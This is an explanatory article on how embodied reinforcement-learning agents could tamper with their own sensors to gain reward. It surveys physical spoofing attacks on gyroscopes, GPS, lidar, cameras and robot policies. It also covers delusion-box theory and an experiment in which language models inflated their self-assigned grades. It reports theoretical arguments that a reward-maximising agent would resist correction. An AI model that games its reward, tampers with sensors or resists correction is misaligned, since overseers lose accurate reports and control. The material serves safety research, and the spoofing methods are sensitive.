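# Sensor tampering as a route to reward tampering in embodied reinforcement learning agents

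## What does it mean for a robot to tamper with its own sensors?

A learning machine tampers with its sensors when it changes how their readings relate to the facts that matter for its task, so that it scores well without doing the task. This is a kind of reward tampering, in which an agent improperly influences whatever produces its own reward. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, a method in which a machine learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. It takes a particular form in embodied agents, which sense and act through a physical or simulated body, because a robot's arms may be able to reach its own cameras and gauges.

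### The learning loop

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns from rewards rather than by being shown what to do. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a home-cleaning robot that receives positive reward for moving a mug towards the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Over many attempts, the robot learns the movements that earn positive reward.

In a factory version, a robot with an arm and a movable head stands at a bench and has to fit a metal part squarely into a slot. The picture from a camera on its head determines whether an attempt counts as a success.

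The *state* is the true condition of the world at a given moment, including where the arm is, where the part lies, and whether it sits square. The *agent*, the part of the robot that learns and chooses, has no direct access to the state. It gets an *observation* from the sensors, here an image and a set of joint angles. The *policy* is the rule that selects an *action*, such as the voltages for the motors, based on what the agent has observed. The arm moves, the state changes, and a new image arrives with a *reward*, which is 1 if the image passes as a correctly seated part and 0 if it does not. The learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely, and the cycle repeats.

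Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, formulates the aim as finding a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. Murphy also says that modellers often simplify the problem by assuming that the observation reveals the hidden state of the environment. Under that assumption, a part that looks seated is seated, but a camera on a factory floor can't guarantee this.

Where the agent ends and its environment begins also matters. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, including a robot's motors, linkages and sensing hardware. They argue that the reward computation also lies outside the agent, because it defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This is a rule for setting up a problem, and an engineer still has to make it true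 of a real machine. The rule also doesn't protect the robot's camera, which is part of the environment that the agent's actions are meant to change.

### What produces the reward

The same chapter has an example of a pick-and-place arm that receives +1 for each object it places, with a small penalty for jerky motion. The example omits how to check that the object is in place. On a real bench, some apparatus has to do this. It is called the *reward process*, and it includes everything that produces the number the agent trains on.

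At the bench, the reward process starts with a sensor, the camera. The reward function is a program that takes in the camera's image and returns 1 or 0. Many systems also have a feedback giver, a person (or a model standing in for one) who marks some attempts as right or wrong, and engineers use those marks to train or correct the program. This arrangement is appealing because people often find it easier to judge whether an outcome has occurred than to specify it in full (DeepMind, 2020). But if the feedback giver works from the same camera, a false image can mislead both the feedback giver and the program.

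Sensor tampering is interference with the observation that the reward model uses. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) lists this observation among the components an agent might interfere with, along with the feedback, the code that implements the reward model, and the machine register that holds the reward signal.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of reward, because the reward process can go wrong. The *intended reward* is the score that would match the designer's task exactly. The *observed reward* is the score that the agent receives, and it is the only one that trains the policy.

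Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, use this split to define when learning has gone astray. Write R for the observed reward and R* for the intended one, and let J_R(π) and J_R*(π) stand for the total of each that a policy π can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. A change of policy from π to π′ induces *reward hacking* if

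J_R(π′) > J_R(π) but J_R*(π′) < J_R*(π).

Suppose that the bench robot at first seats 60 parts in 100 attempts and that the camera registers all 60. Under a new policy, the camera registers 100 successes while the robot seats none. Without discounting, the observed total rises from 60 to 100 and the intended total falls from 60 to zero. The learning algorithm receives only the observed total, so it treats the new policy as an improvement. However, the two inequalities don't show how the totals diverged, so they cannot distinguish tampering from other kinds of reward hacking.

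The intended reward is also much harder to measure than to define. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation platform for studying tampering. The true reward comes from the simulator's internal state and is used only for evaluation, so the agent never sees it. The paper adds that it may be possible to compute such a reward efficiently only in simulation. At a real bench, somebody would have to take the parts out and inspect them. Standard reinforcement learning avoids the issue by assuming that the reward the agent observes always matches the true reward, which Kumar and colleagues call the secure feedback assumption.

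### Five ways to a false success

The bench robot could receive an unearned reward of 1 because of a fault, such as condensation on the lens that blurs the image and leads the program to mistake a crooked part for a straight one. Nobody has acted on the camera, and the same condensation could just as easily have made the robot miss a reward it had earned.

In *sensor spoofing*, an outside attacker deliberately causes a false reading, such as making the camera register a seated part when the slot is empty. The robot did nothing to cause this, but if it happens during training, the policy will adjust to the false reward as it would to any other.

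*Reward gaming* does not require a false sensor reading. Opryshko and colleagues cite an agent that has to stack blocks and is rewarded for the height of a block's bottom face, which it can raise by flipping the block over. Similarly, if the program at the bench checked only that one edge of the part was at the right height, the robot might learn to tip the part on its side. The camera would show the tipped part accurately and the program would run as written, but the programmers would have specified the wrong condition.

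Tampering with the reward function means changing the program, its output or the feedback that trains it. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes a bug in some Super Mario environments that lets the right sequence of moves execute arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to redefine the score. To do something similar, the bench robot would have to alter the program that grades its images. Kumar and colleagues observe that robotics researchers often physically isolate the robot's working area from the machines that calculate rewards and run the learning, which puts this route out of reach in many set-ups. This separation protects the camera much less, because a camera used to judge the work needs a view of it.

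In *sensor tampering*, the robot corrupts the program's inputs without changing the program itself. For example, the robot puts a picture of a correctly seated part in front of the lens, and the program, working correctly, returns 1. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that stops driving after it discovers a bug in its satellite navigation receiver that lets it appear to be at the destination.

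Research on spoofing comes from computer security and research on reward tampering from AI safety, but both concern how a sensor reading can fail to match what it is meant to measure. Spoofing studies show which false readings people can produce in real sensors, and reward-tampering studies show when a learning agent would gain by producing them.

### Turning the head and covering the lens

A robot that puts a picture in front of its camera's lens is tampering with the camera, but the obvious definition of tampering, as changing the relation between the world and the image, does not cover this case. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, which is now the picture.

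Everitt and colleagues therefore tie their definition to the task-relevant facts, which at the bench means whether the part sits square in the slot. A reward function relies on some relation between those facts and the readings, and some variation in the relation is usually acceptable. An agent tampers with the input to its reward function if it "changes the relationship beyond its intended range of variation". (They also build a formal model around this idea, with a variable for the relation itself.)

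They define "the relationship" only loosely, by their own account. It concerns how the reading would have differed if someone had altered the task-relevant fact a moment earlier. When the view of the slot is clear, knocking the part crooked changes the image and turns the 1 into a 0, but with the picture in place, it affects neither the image nor the reading.

When the robot turns its head so that the camera points at the wall, the image is the same whether the part is straight or crooked. By this thought experiment alone, turning the head looks as bad as putting a picture over the lens. Yet Everitt and colleagues use head-turning as their example of acceptable variation, and the reason must be the words "intended range". Engineers who mount a camera on a movable head expect it to point elsewhere some of the time, and they can write a program that gives reward only for an image of the slot.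 They did not plan for a picture over the lens. The difference between the two acts therefore depends partly on what the designers intended, so measuring the camera or the light would not be enough to tell whether an act is tampering.

### Where the line is hard to draw

Designers may never have worked out the intended range. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with tampering with the reward function. They say that whether it has happened depends on which part of the environment one interprets as the reward function, so one cannot tell from the standard mathematical description of the environment.

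DeepMind reported a borderline case in which an agent learning to grasp objects misled its human evaluator by placing its hand between the camera and the object. The camera worked normally, and the task required moving the hand in front of it. But the image no longer showed whether the hand held the object, which is the same problem as with the picture over the lens. DeepMind classed the case as specification gaming and attributed the error to mistaken human feedback. Specification gaming covers every kind of unintended reward, so the label does little to settle whether the agent tampered with its sensor.

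Other cases look like hiding things from a camera but are probably not tampering. Dharna and colleagues mention a cleaning robot that has to minimise visible clutter and might do so by pushing things into the wrong cabinets and under tables. If the camera never covered the insides of the cabinets, putting things there doesn't change the relation between clutter and image. This is gaming, because the designers asked for less visible clutter and got it.

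The literature does not use the word "gaming" consistently either. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from reward tampering at the start of their paper but later describe input tampering as a type of gaming. It seems cleaner to keep "gaming" for cases where the reward process stays intact.

One way to distinguish tampering from gaming is by how each can be repaired. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and colleagues hold that better reward models can in principle solve gaming, whereas tampering bypasses or changes the reward model. This distinction works less well for sensors, because a better reward function would sometimes prevent tampering too. For example, a reward function with access to everything the robot had done, not just the latest image, could withhold reward from a robot that had covered its lens. Dharna and colleagues had a related difficulty classifying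 simulated hide-and-seek players that won by running away forever behind a wall they carried. The case could have been classified as a flawed reward or a flawed environment, and Dharna and colleagues chose the environment because the hide-and-seek researchers had repaired both.

It can also be hard to tell a fault from tampering. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to preserve the conditions under which its feedback works. A robot that throws dust on its lens as it works, and never learns to avoid this, could be doing either. They can measure corruption, the discrepancy between a feedback channel's input and output values. However, random exploration can cause some corruption even in an agent with no incentive to tamper. They recommend looking at corruption together with task performance, and comparing both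 against a baseline agent.

Opryshko and colleagues built this ambiguity into two simulated running robots, which collect a bonus when they move in a way that makes a modelled sensor fail. A single failure would be an accident, but a policy that has learned to run that way because of the bonus is much closer to tampering, though a single run might look the same in both cases.

Ordinary useful actions can also disturb feedback. Kumar and colleagues imagine a software assistant that learns from an on-screen survey and increases the user's screen magnification. The change mostly affects the user's work, but it may also make parts of the survey harder to notice. The bench robot has the same problem whenever its arm must pass between the camera and the slot.

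A robot can tamper with its camera in this sense without understanding cameras. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. They leave open whether an agent would need advanced causal reasoning to act on such a goal. A policy might learn to cover the lens only because reward followed when it did so in training.

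## Which robot sensors have outside attackers made report false readings?

Security researchers have produced false readings in satellite receivers, lidar, cameras, gyroscopes, accelerometers, ultrasonic sensors and radar. Their tests range from single chips on a laboratory bench to a drone in flight. These tests provide more evidence about how sensors produce false readings than about how a complete robot would respond to them.

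Spoofing is possible because a sensor usually measures a physical effect that normally accompanies the thing its user cares about, and an attacker can sometimes produce that effect without the thing itself. The Register's *Want to bring down that pesky drone?* (2017) divides sensors into passive ones, such as gyroscopes, which measure their surroundings, and active ones, such as radar and sonar, which send out a signal and measure what returns. Attackers can add a false signal to what a passive sensor picks up, or give an active sensor a false echo.

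### Gyroscopes and accelerometers

Drones use gyroscopes, which measure rotation, to stay level. The small, cheap gyroscopes in most drones contain a vibrating mass that moves sideways when the chip rotates, and the size of that movement determines the reading. Loud sound at the structure's resonant frequency can also shake the mass, causing a false reading while the chip is still.

Engineers already knew that noise made these gyroscopes less accurate. In 2015, Son, Shin and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use this effect to bring down a drone, in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*. They first tested 15 gyroscope models on the bench, and sound disturbed seven of them. A motionless gyroscope should give nearly constant readings, but in the worst case sound increased their spread 31-fold. The other eight models may not be safe either, because the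 manufacturers' documents listed resonances for five of them that the tests missed.

Son and colleagues then built two drones, each with a gyroscope from the vulnerable group. Sound made the first drone lose control and crash in all 20 trials. Its flight software calculated the motor speeds from the pilot's commands and unchecked gyroscope readings. The false rotation readings outweighed the pilot's commands, and the motor speeds swung between their upper and lower limits. When the sound stopped, the drone could climb again.

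The second drone kept flying normally. Sound disturbed its gyroscope only about the axis that gives the drone's heading, which an onboard magnetometer also measured. Son and colleagues attribute the attack's failure to this. But comparing the two drones doesn't show how much the magnetometer helped, because sound disturbed the first drone's gyroscope about all three axes, including the two used to keep a drone level.

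These were real flights, but Son and colleagues gave themselves a large advantage by attaching the sound source to the drone, partly because it was hard to aim at a drone in the air. They only calculated how far away an attacker could stand. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) points out that the attack also gave them no control over where the drone went. Later attacks controlled a gyroscope's output for longer.

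The difference between disrupting a sensor and choosing its reading matters for reward, since a robot needs a particular reading to register a false success. Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, in *WALNUT* (2017), set out to choose the readings of accelerometers, which measure acceleration through the movement of a tiny mass on springs. Sound can push this mass too. They modelled the result as a sum:

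ŝ(t) = s(t) + A·sₐ(t)

Here ŝ(t) is the measured acceleration at time t, s(t) is the true acceleration, sₐ(t) is the false acceleration caused by sound, and A is the share of the sound's effect that reaches the sensor. To check the model, the researchers shook an accelerometer while playing a sound, and its output matched the sum of the shaking and the sound's effect. A program cannot separate the true acceleration from the false using a single value of ŝ(t).

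Trippel and colleagues tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. Sound could make 15 of them falsely report vibration and 13 falsely report steady acceleration in one direction. The circuits that amplify and filter the signal failed to remove the effect of the sound before it reached any software. The attackers in this study could not touch the target, but they could examine an identical device beforehand.

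Two demonstrations targeted whole devices rather than single chips. In one, a fitness tracker counted 3,000 steps an hour that nobody had taken. In the other, a phone app steered a toy car using the phone's accelerometer, and a music file played on the same phone took over the steering. The phone's output had corrupted its own sensor, although people had designed the music to do this.

A false reading from one sensor can also disrupt another. Many drones carry a camera on a motorised mount, with a gyroscope that detects unwanted movement so that the motors can cancel it. *Banshee* (2026) describes an attack that uses sound to make this gyroscope register movement that isn't happening. The motors then turn the steady camera to compensate, which can make a tracking program switch to the wrong target. The direction of the turn is partly random.

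Attackers can also use electromagnetic interference. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jang and colleagues in which such interference corrupted the link between a drone's motion sensors and its flight controller, and the system failed. But both acoustic and electromagnetic attacks are hard to carry out in the field. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, these attacks require close proximity and precise alignment, and background noise, shielding and the way a sensor is mounted can make them fail.

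### Satellite positioning

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals, on the assumption that these come directly from satellites. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, note that GPS signals lack robust authentication. Attackers who transmit convincing imitations can therefore change the position a receiver reports. Li and colleagues also describe attacks that rebroadcast genuine signals after a delay, which makes the arrival times wrong.

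A false position can send a vehicle off its route or off the road, but Zhang and colleagues consider such attacks fairly imprecise. Because of noise and incomplete knowledge of the target, an attacker is often accurate only to within metres. Modern vehicles also combine the satellite position with data from motion sensors, lidar and cameras. This *sensor fusion* reduces the effect of an error in any one source.

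Combining satellite positioning with other sensors did not prevent one attack that Zhang and colleagues review. Shen and colleagues found moments when the satellite position could outweigh more reliable sensors, and false positions at those moments led to off-road deviations. According to Li and colleagues, the test used driving data sets, so it is weaker evidence of how often the attack would succeed against a moving car.

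Errors in position can disrupt a vehicle's perception as well as its navigation. Feng and colleagues report an attack in which a false position disrupted the detection of traffic lights, because the vehicle used a map to find them. In simulation, the vehicle ran red lights. Another attack corrupted the lidar's correction for the vehicle's own movement, so nearby objects went missing or appeared in the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this attack is feasible, because its designers assumed that the attacker could see the victim's lidar data.

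### Cameras

Attacks on cameras can interfere with how the camera records an image or with how a program infers from it what is in the scene. Strong light, infrared light or a laser can distort the image, and sound can blur it by disturbing the camera's stabiliser. In these cases the camera's reading itself is false, because the image no longer shows the scene as it is.

*Adversarial patches* are printed patterns that cause an image-recognition program to miss an object, detect one that isn't there or confuse one object with another. The camera records the patch correctly, but the program misidentifies what is in the image. Security researchers usually count patches as attacks on perception, so figures for "sensor attacks" often include many cases in which the sensor was working properly.

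Some drones use a downward-facing camera as a motion sensor. It measures how the ground moves beneath the drone, on the assumption that the visible features belong to the ground. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks in which projected light adds false features that do not move as the ground does, which makes the drone drift. The effect is strongest indoors and at low altitude.

Distance and movement make camera attacks harder. An attacker prepares a patch in advance, but the camera's view of it changes as the vehicle approaches. According to Zhang and colleagues, attacks with light work less well at close range because a nearby object fills more of the image and has more detail to hide. An attacker at the factory bench would face much less variation, because the camera there watches the same slot from roughly the same place all day.

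### Lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors

Lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors measure distance by sending out a signal and timing its return. Lidar uses laser light, radar uses radio waves, and ultrasonic sensors use sound too high for people to hear. Each sensor treats a returning signal as a reflection of the one it sent, so an attacker who sends a false return can make an object seem to appear, disappear or move.

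A lidar outputs a cloud of points in three dimensions, each marking a place where light seems to have bounced off something. False points can form a "ghost" car or hide a real one. Feng and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Cao and colleagues showed that carefully chosen false points could affect a vehicle's driving decisions as well as its detection of objects. Choosing the points carefully was an advance on merely adding them, because a detection program may ignore a few stray points.

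Zhang and colleagues say that some lidar attacks used false points optimised in simulation, and that it is unclear how reliably attackers can reproduce those points in the real world. Attackers have succeeded against certain lidar hardware, but newer models include countermeasures. Close objects are the most likely to make a car brake hard, but creating a false one within five metres of a modern lidar remains difficult because a real object at that distance would return a dense and detailed set of points.

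Radar attacks have produced ghost objects, hidden real ones and changed the apparent distance or direction of others. Some use no transmitter, only a surface made to reflect radio waves misleadingly. Cars rely on radar for emergency braking and for detecting vehicles in blind spots, so a false reading could be dangerous. But the false signal weakens with distance, and hiding an object requires a signal strong enough to saturate the victim's radar.

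Ultrasonic sensors usually measure short distances. Li and colleagues cite three studies in which false echoes changed the measured distance, and a fourth in which loud interference caused the sensor to miss objects and destabilised the vehicle's automatic control. They list "real-world data" for all four and for six radar attacks, which could mean either bench measurements or tests on a moving vehicle.

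### How a false reading fails to change what a vehicle does

A false reading has to pass through several stages of software to cause a crash. In a conventional self-driving car, perception programs identify objects, while localisation programs estimate the car's position. Other programs track the objects and predict where they will go. A planner then chooses a path, and a controller steers and brakes. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers and drew a graph for each attack, in which each point is an error and each link shows the conditions for one error to cause the next.

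One example is a ghost car created by false lidar points. The lidar program first has to classify the points as a car. Many vehicles then compare the result with the camera's, which shows an empty road. The ghost survives this comparison only if the software gives the lidar's evidence more weight than the camera's. The ghost also has to persist long enough that the software doesn't filter it out as noise. Finally, it has to be close to the vehicle's path, or appear to be heading there, for the planner to brake.

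An attack can fail at any of these points. If false lidar data hide a pedestrian, the camera may still detect the pedestrian, in which case the car will stop. Most attacks in the review depend on a condition of this sort, and some work only if the vehicle uses no sensor other than the one under attack.

The review also found that researchers had evaluated only four of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation under sensor fusion. This lack of testing makes many claims that attacks are dangerous look weaker, but it also weakens the claim that they aren't dangerous, because nobody can say how many of the other 55 would have failed under fusion.

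Some attacks designed with sensor fusion in mind have been very effective. Li and colleagues describe an attack by Hallyburton and colleagues that used only false lidar data and compromised all eight perception algorithms tested, including some that combined lidar with a camera. In later work, Cao and colleagues 3D-printed objects that fooled camera and lidar at the same time. A second sensor helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first one's and the software gives it enough weight.

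Attackers may also have to sustain a false reading, because tracking programs and filters smooth out brief errors and a single false frame may have no effect. In one study of attacks on motion prediction, sustaining the error for six frames was much harder than producing it once. Zhang and colleagues also checked published attacks against Apollo, the open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. One attack relied on small errors in the position of a parked car, which a prediction program would turn into a false forecast of movement. Apollo would not make a forecast for a stationary car, so the attack would fail before reaching the planner.

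Zhang and colleagues say that misread signs, slow detection and false predictions lead to collisions only in carefully designed scenarios. For example, a car that misreads a stop sign may drive into a junction, but it will hit something only if another vehicle is there. A false obstacle straight ahead has a much more direct effect.

Small errors can also grow as one program passes its output to the next. Zhang and colleagues shifted a car's estimate of its own position by less than a metre in recorded driving data. In one example, the prediction program then forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. The cameras and lidars had all worked correctly, but the software had placed what they detected in the wrong part of the map. The demonstration used selected recordings, and Zhang and colleagues say that a full assessment would need real-world tests.

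Two specialists drew each graph by hand and settled their disagreements by discussion. Fifteen other researchers reviewed graphs of papers they had written or knew well. They mostly found them accurate, but only 53% approved of how the graphs represented uncertainty. The method is good at showing where an attack could fail, but it doesn't estimate how likely that is.

A reward can depend on far fewer components than a self-driving car's steering does. At the factory bench, one program takes one camera's image and returns a reward of 1 or 0. No second sensor checks the camera, no tracker smooths out a bad frame, and no planner has to act on the image. A false image that would not affect the car's steering could therefore still produce a false reward.

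### Robots with learned policies

Zhang and colleagues left out vehicles in which one learned model turns sensor data into driving commands. Many newer robots work in roughly this way, using a *vision-language-action model* that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", into movements. In *SoK*, another review, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) say that robots run by large pretrained models face both the older risk of sensor spoofing and new risks.

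Researchers have tested many attacks on foundation models that control robots, mostly through the camera. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) records 58 attacks, 29 of them on perception and sensors. Patches and misleading textures are prominent among these, and the survey singles out *Phantom Menace* as a study that directly examines physical attacks on sensors. Another survey, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), explains that the interference in *Phantom Menace* reaches the camera as a physical signal and corrupts the data before any digital processing.

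Patch attacks can make robot control models fail at most of their attempts. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) reports tests of two open-source models, OpenVLA and π0, on four groups of simulated tasks. Under a patch attack called VLA-Hijack, OpenVLA succeeded in at most 7% of attempts in any group, and π0 in 8% to 40%. The researchers had prepared the patch on only one of the four groups, so it did not need to be tailored to each task.

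The same paper tested a "phantom robot", a second robot arm added to the camera's view. OpenVLA again succeeded in at most 7% of attempts, while π0 succeeded in between 25% and 61%. A result for one robot policy is therefore weak evidence about another.

*One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) moves from simulation to physical patches. The same printed pattern works against several kinds of learned policy, and its position determines which object the robot fails to handle properly. The attacker therefore has some choice, but only over how the task is disrupted. None of these camera studies examined whether a false image could make a failed task count as a success.

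*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* points out that a learned policy's errors can grow over time, because each wrong movement changes what the camera sees next. A robot arm that reaches slightly to the left has to continue from there, whereas an image classifier's mistake doesn't affect the next picture. This is one reason to expect learned policies to be more fragile than conventional vehicles.

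There is much less evidence for other sensors. Li and colleagues reviewed more than 500 papers, and their table of attacks on motion and distance sensing has 20 entries: six for satellite receivers, six for radar, four for inertial sensors and four for ultrasonic sensors. Each entry names the sensor that researchers attacked, but none names a learned robot policy, so the table does not show how such a policy would respond to false rotation, position or echo readings.

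Touch sensors are a particularly important gap in the evidence for robots that handle objects. Feng and colleagues warn that false force readings could lead a robot to crush something or injure someone. They also suggest that false signals from cameras, lidar, motion sensors, satellite receivers or touch sensors could mislead a vision-language-action model about which objects are present and what it can do with them. These predictions are plausible but do not come from tests.

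### From the laboratory to the field

Laboratory attacks often depend on conditions that an outside attacker would struggle to reproduce. Son and colleagues' sound source travelled with the drone, and some lidar studies assumed that an attacker could place false points exactly as planned. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* lists what a physical attack on a robot's camera must withstand, including changes in distance, lighting and viewing angle, obstructed views, and automatic exposure adjustment. It recommends that future studies report whether an attack works in the physical world, on other robots and over long tasks.

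Li and colleagues give two reasons why this gap is hard to close. Researchers cannot ethically run tests in which a robot might hurt someone, and simulators do not reproduce real physics and human behaviour well enough to replace such tests. Weaknesses also vary between devices because of small differences in materials, manufacturing and signal processing. Even in Son and colleagues' bench tests, gyroscopes of the same model responded differently to the same sound, although all 12 chips of the model they examined most closely were vulnerable.

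## Why would an agent that maximises reward prefer a false reading?

An agent that maximises observed reward will choose a false reading over doing the task whenever it expects the false reading to yield more reward. At the factory bench, a picture of a seated part produces the same reward of 1 as a part that is actually seated, and the picture may be easier to arrange or may work more often.

This leaves open how confident the agent must be that tampering will work, whether an agent with a different aim would behave better, and whether the layout of the sensors matters. Theorists have studied these questions in idealised agents, first with a thought experiment called the delusion box and later with causal diagrams.

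### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, divide an agent's surroundings into two parts. The inner environment is the world in which the task takes place. Between it and the agent sits the delusion box, through which every observation has to pass. If the inner environment sends out the observation oᵉ, the agent receives

o = d(oᵉ)

where d is a function that the agent itself supplies. Each of its actions has two components, an ordinary action such as moving an arm and a program for the box to run. At the start, d changes nothing and the agent sees the world as it is. But the agent can replace d with a function that always gives a reward of 1, and it then receives 1 whatever happens in the inner environment.

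The box stands for any mechanism that lets an agent change its own inputs. Ring and Orseau think a capable agent in the real world would probably find one, because it would have so much control over its immediate surroundings.

A robot cannot usually submit a program to rewrite its camera images, but it can change the world in ways that have the same effect. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models this situation more closely. An inner reward passes through a "self-delusion function", which depends on the state of the world, before the agent observes it. If the agent has altered its reward sensor to always report 1, the function returns 1 for any inner reward. This behaviour is commonly called "wireheading", after laboratory rats that neglected food to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres.

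### How sure does the agent have to be?

Ring and Orseau's reward-maximising agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The agent is unsure whether a delusion box exists, and assigns probability P to its existence. Let r be the average reward it expects without using the box.

If the agent tries to use the box, it gets 1 when the box exists and at worst 0 when it doesn't, so its expected reward is at least P. If it works honestly, it expects r when the box exists. For the case in which there is no box, Ring and Orseau credit honest work with 1, the highest reward possible. The expected reward from honest work is therefore at most

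P·r + (1 − P)·1 = 1 − P(1 − r).

The box is certain to be the better choice once P exceeds this amount:

P > 1 − P(1 − r)
P(2 − r) > 1
P > 1/(2 − r).

Suppose the bench robot seats half of its parts, so r is 0.5. It will use the box once it is more than 67% sure that the box exists, since 1/1.5 is about 0.67. If it seats 90% of its parts, the threshold rises to 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A more skilled robot has less to gain from a false reading and more to lose if the trick fails. A robot that never fails would have a threshold of 1, so it would never use the box.

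Ring and Orseau say that the agent uses the box "no later than" this point because their comparison favours honest work. If honest work yielded a reward of r whether or not the box existed, the agent would try the box as soon as P exceeded r. The threshold would then fall from 0.67 to 0.5 for the mediocre robot, but only from 0.91 to 0.9 for the skilled one.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, restates the argument and adds that exploration can bring P as close to 1 as the agent likes. He also points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments look formal but are not complete proofs.

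*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) gives a full proof for an agent that has no doubt about the box. It assumes that one action, available in every state, always produces an observed reward of 1, and that no honest action has an expected reward above some limit r_task, which is less than 1. Later rewards are discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay.

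An agent that always takes the manipulating action collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ), the most that any agent could collect. If it takes one honest action first, it gets at most r_task for that step and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards. The difference is at least

1/(1 − γ) − r_task − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r_task,

which is greater than zero. Even a single honest step is a loss, and this holds for an agent that cares only about the next reward as well as for one that looks far ahead.

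These assumptions are hard for a robot to meet. An arm that is holding a part may have to put it down before it can tamper with the camera, so the manipulating action isn't available in every state. The assumed limit on honest reward also doesn't hold at the bench if the robot becomes good enough to seat every part. Neither this proof nor the delusion box accounts for what an agent loses by tampering, such as time.

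Africa and Ting also tested the prediction on two language models that graded their own answers and received the grade as reward. On a summarising task, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 when the reward came from an outside measure. The other model inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right. It could do both because the answer and the grade were separate parts of its output, whereas the proof treats honest work and manipulation as alternatives. Neither model had to discover a way to tamper, because the researchers had asked it for a grade.

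### Would an agent with a different aim avoid the box?

Ring and Orseau compared the reward-maximising agent with three others. All four choose actions in the same way and differ only in what they value and when they value it.

The *goal-seeking* agent tries to reach a goal as soon as possible, and each step of delay halves the goal's value. It might seem safer to give an agent a goal than a stream of rewards. But this agent judges whether it has reached the goal from its observations, and the box can supply those. If the box needs k steps to produce a convincing series of observations and honest work needs l steps, the agent uses the box no later than when

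P > 2^(k − l).

For example, if the false series takes three steps and the real task takes ten, the threshold is 1/128, or less than 1%. When the real task is slow, this agent will gamble on the box even if it thinks the box almost certainly doesn't exist.

The *prediction-seeking* agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts its next observation. Because a complicated world is hard to predict, the agent programs the box to produce simple observations and predicts those instead.

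Both of these agents have to replace their observations of the world, so they can no longer perceive it. The reward-maximising agent only has to change the reward and can leave the rest of its observation intact. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to human drug use, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason and take in information.

The *knowledge-seeking* agent is the only one of the four that avoids constant use of the box. It considers every program that could be its environment and tries to rule out as many as it can by some future time. The agent wrote the program that produces the box's output, so that output provides no evidence about the inner environment. Using the box can teach the agent that its world contains a box, but not which of the many such worlds it is in. To narrow these down further, it needs real observations.

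Ring and Orseau's claim covers only consistent use of the box, so the agent might still use it occasionally. They argue for the claim using a version of the agent that already knows its true environment, and say only that they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

Randomness causes a further problem. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says the agent avoids the box provided that the box's programs cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability. Ring and Orseau's agent looks for observations it cannot predict, and random noise is unpredictable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that such agents do badly in environments with randomness because noise distracts them. It contrasts them with agents that maximise the information they expect to gain about which environment they are in. Pure noise contains no such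 information, so the second design looks like the better basis for an agent that leaves the box alone.

However, neither design is much use at a factory bench. A knowledge-seeking robot would not fool itself about the part in the slot, but it would seat the part only if it could learn something from it. Hibbard similarly objects that these agents have very specialised aims, and proposes basing an agent's reward on its beliefs about the world instead.

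Ring and Orseau then consider what happens when the environment can rewrite the agent's code. The reward-maximising agent can get a reward of 1 at every step from the box, so only a change that stops it from using the box could lower its reward. In a simplified case, where the only possible replacement is a program that always sets the box's output to zero, they argue that the best reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to preserve its own code. A robot that has found a reliable false reading would similarly have a reason to stop people from correcting the reading, although the argument for this simplified case doesn't show how strong that reason would be in practice.

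### Causal influence diagrams

The delusion box argument compares expected rewards, which requires numbers. The designers of a real system may not know these numbers but may still know which parts of the system can affect which others. A *causal influence diagram* represents this knowledge as shapes joined by arrows. Squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the rewards it maximises, and circles are everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can directly influence another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what information the agent has when it decides.

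Influence runs only in the direction of the arrows. An agent can therefore have an instrumental goal to influence the camera's image, for example, only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions to the image and on to a reward.

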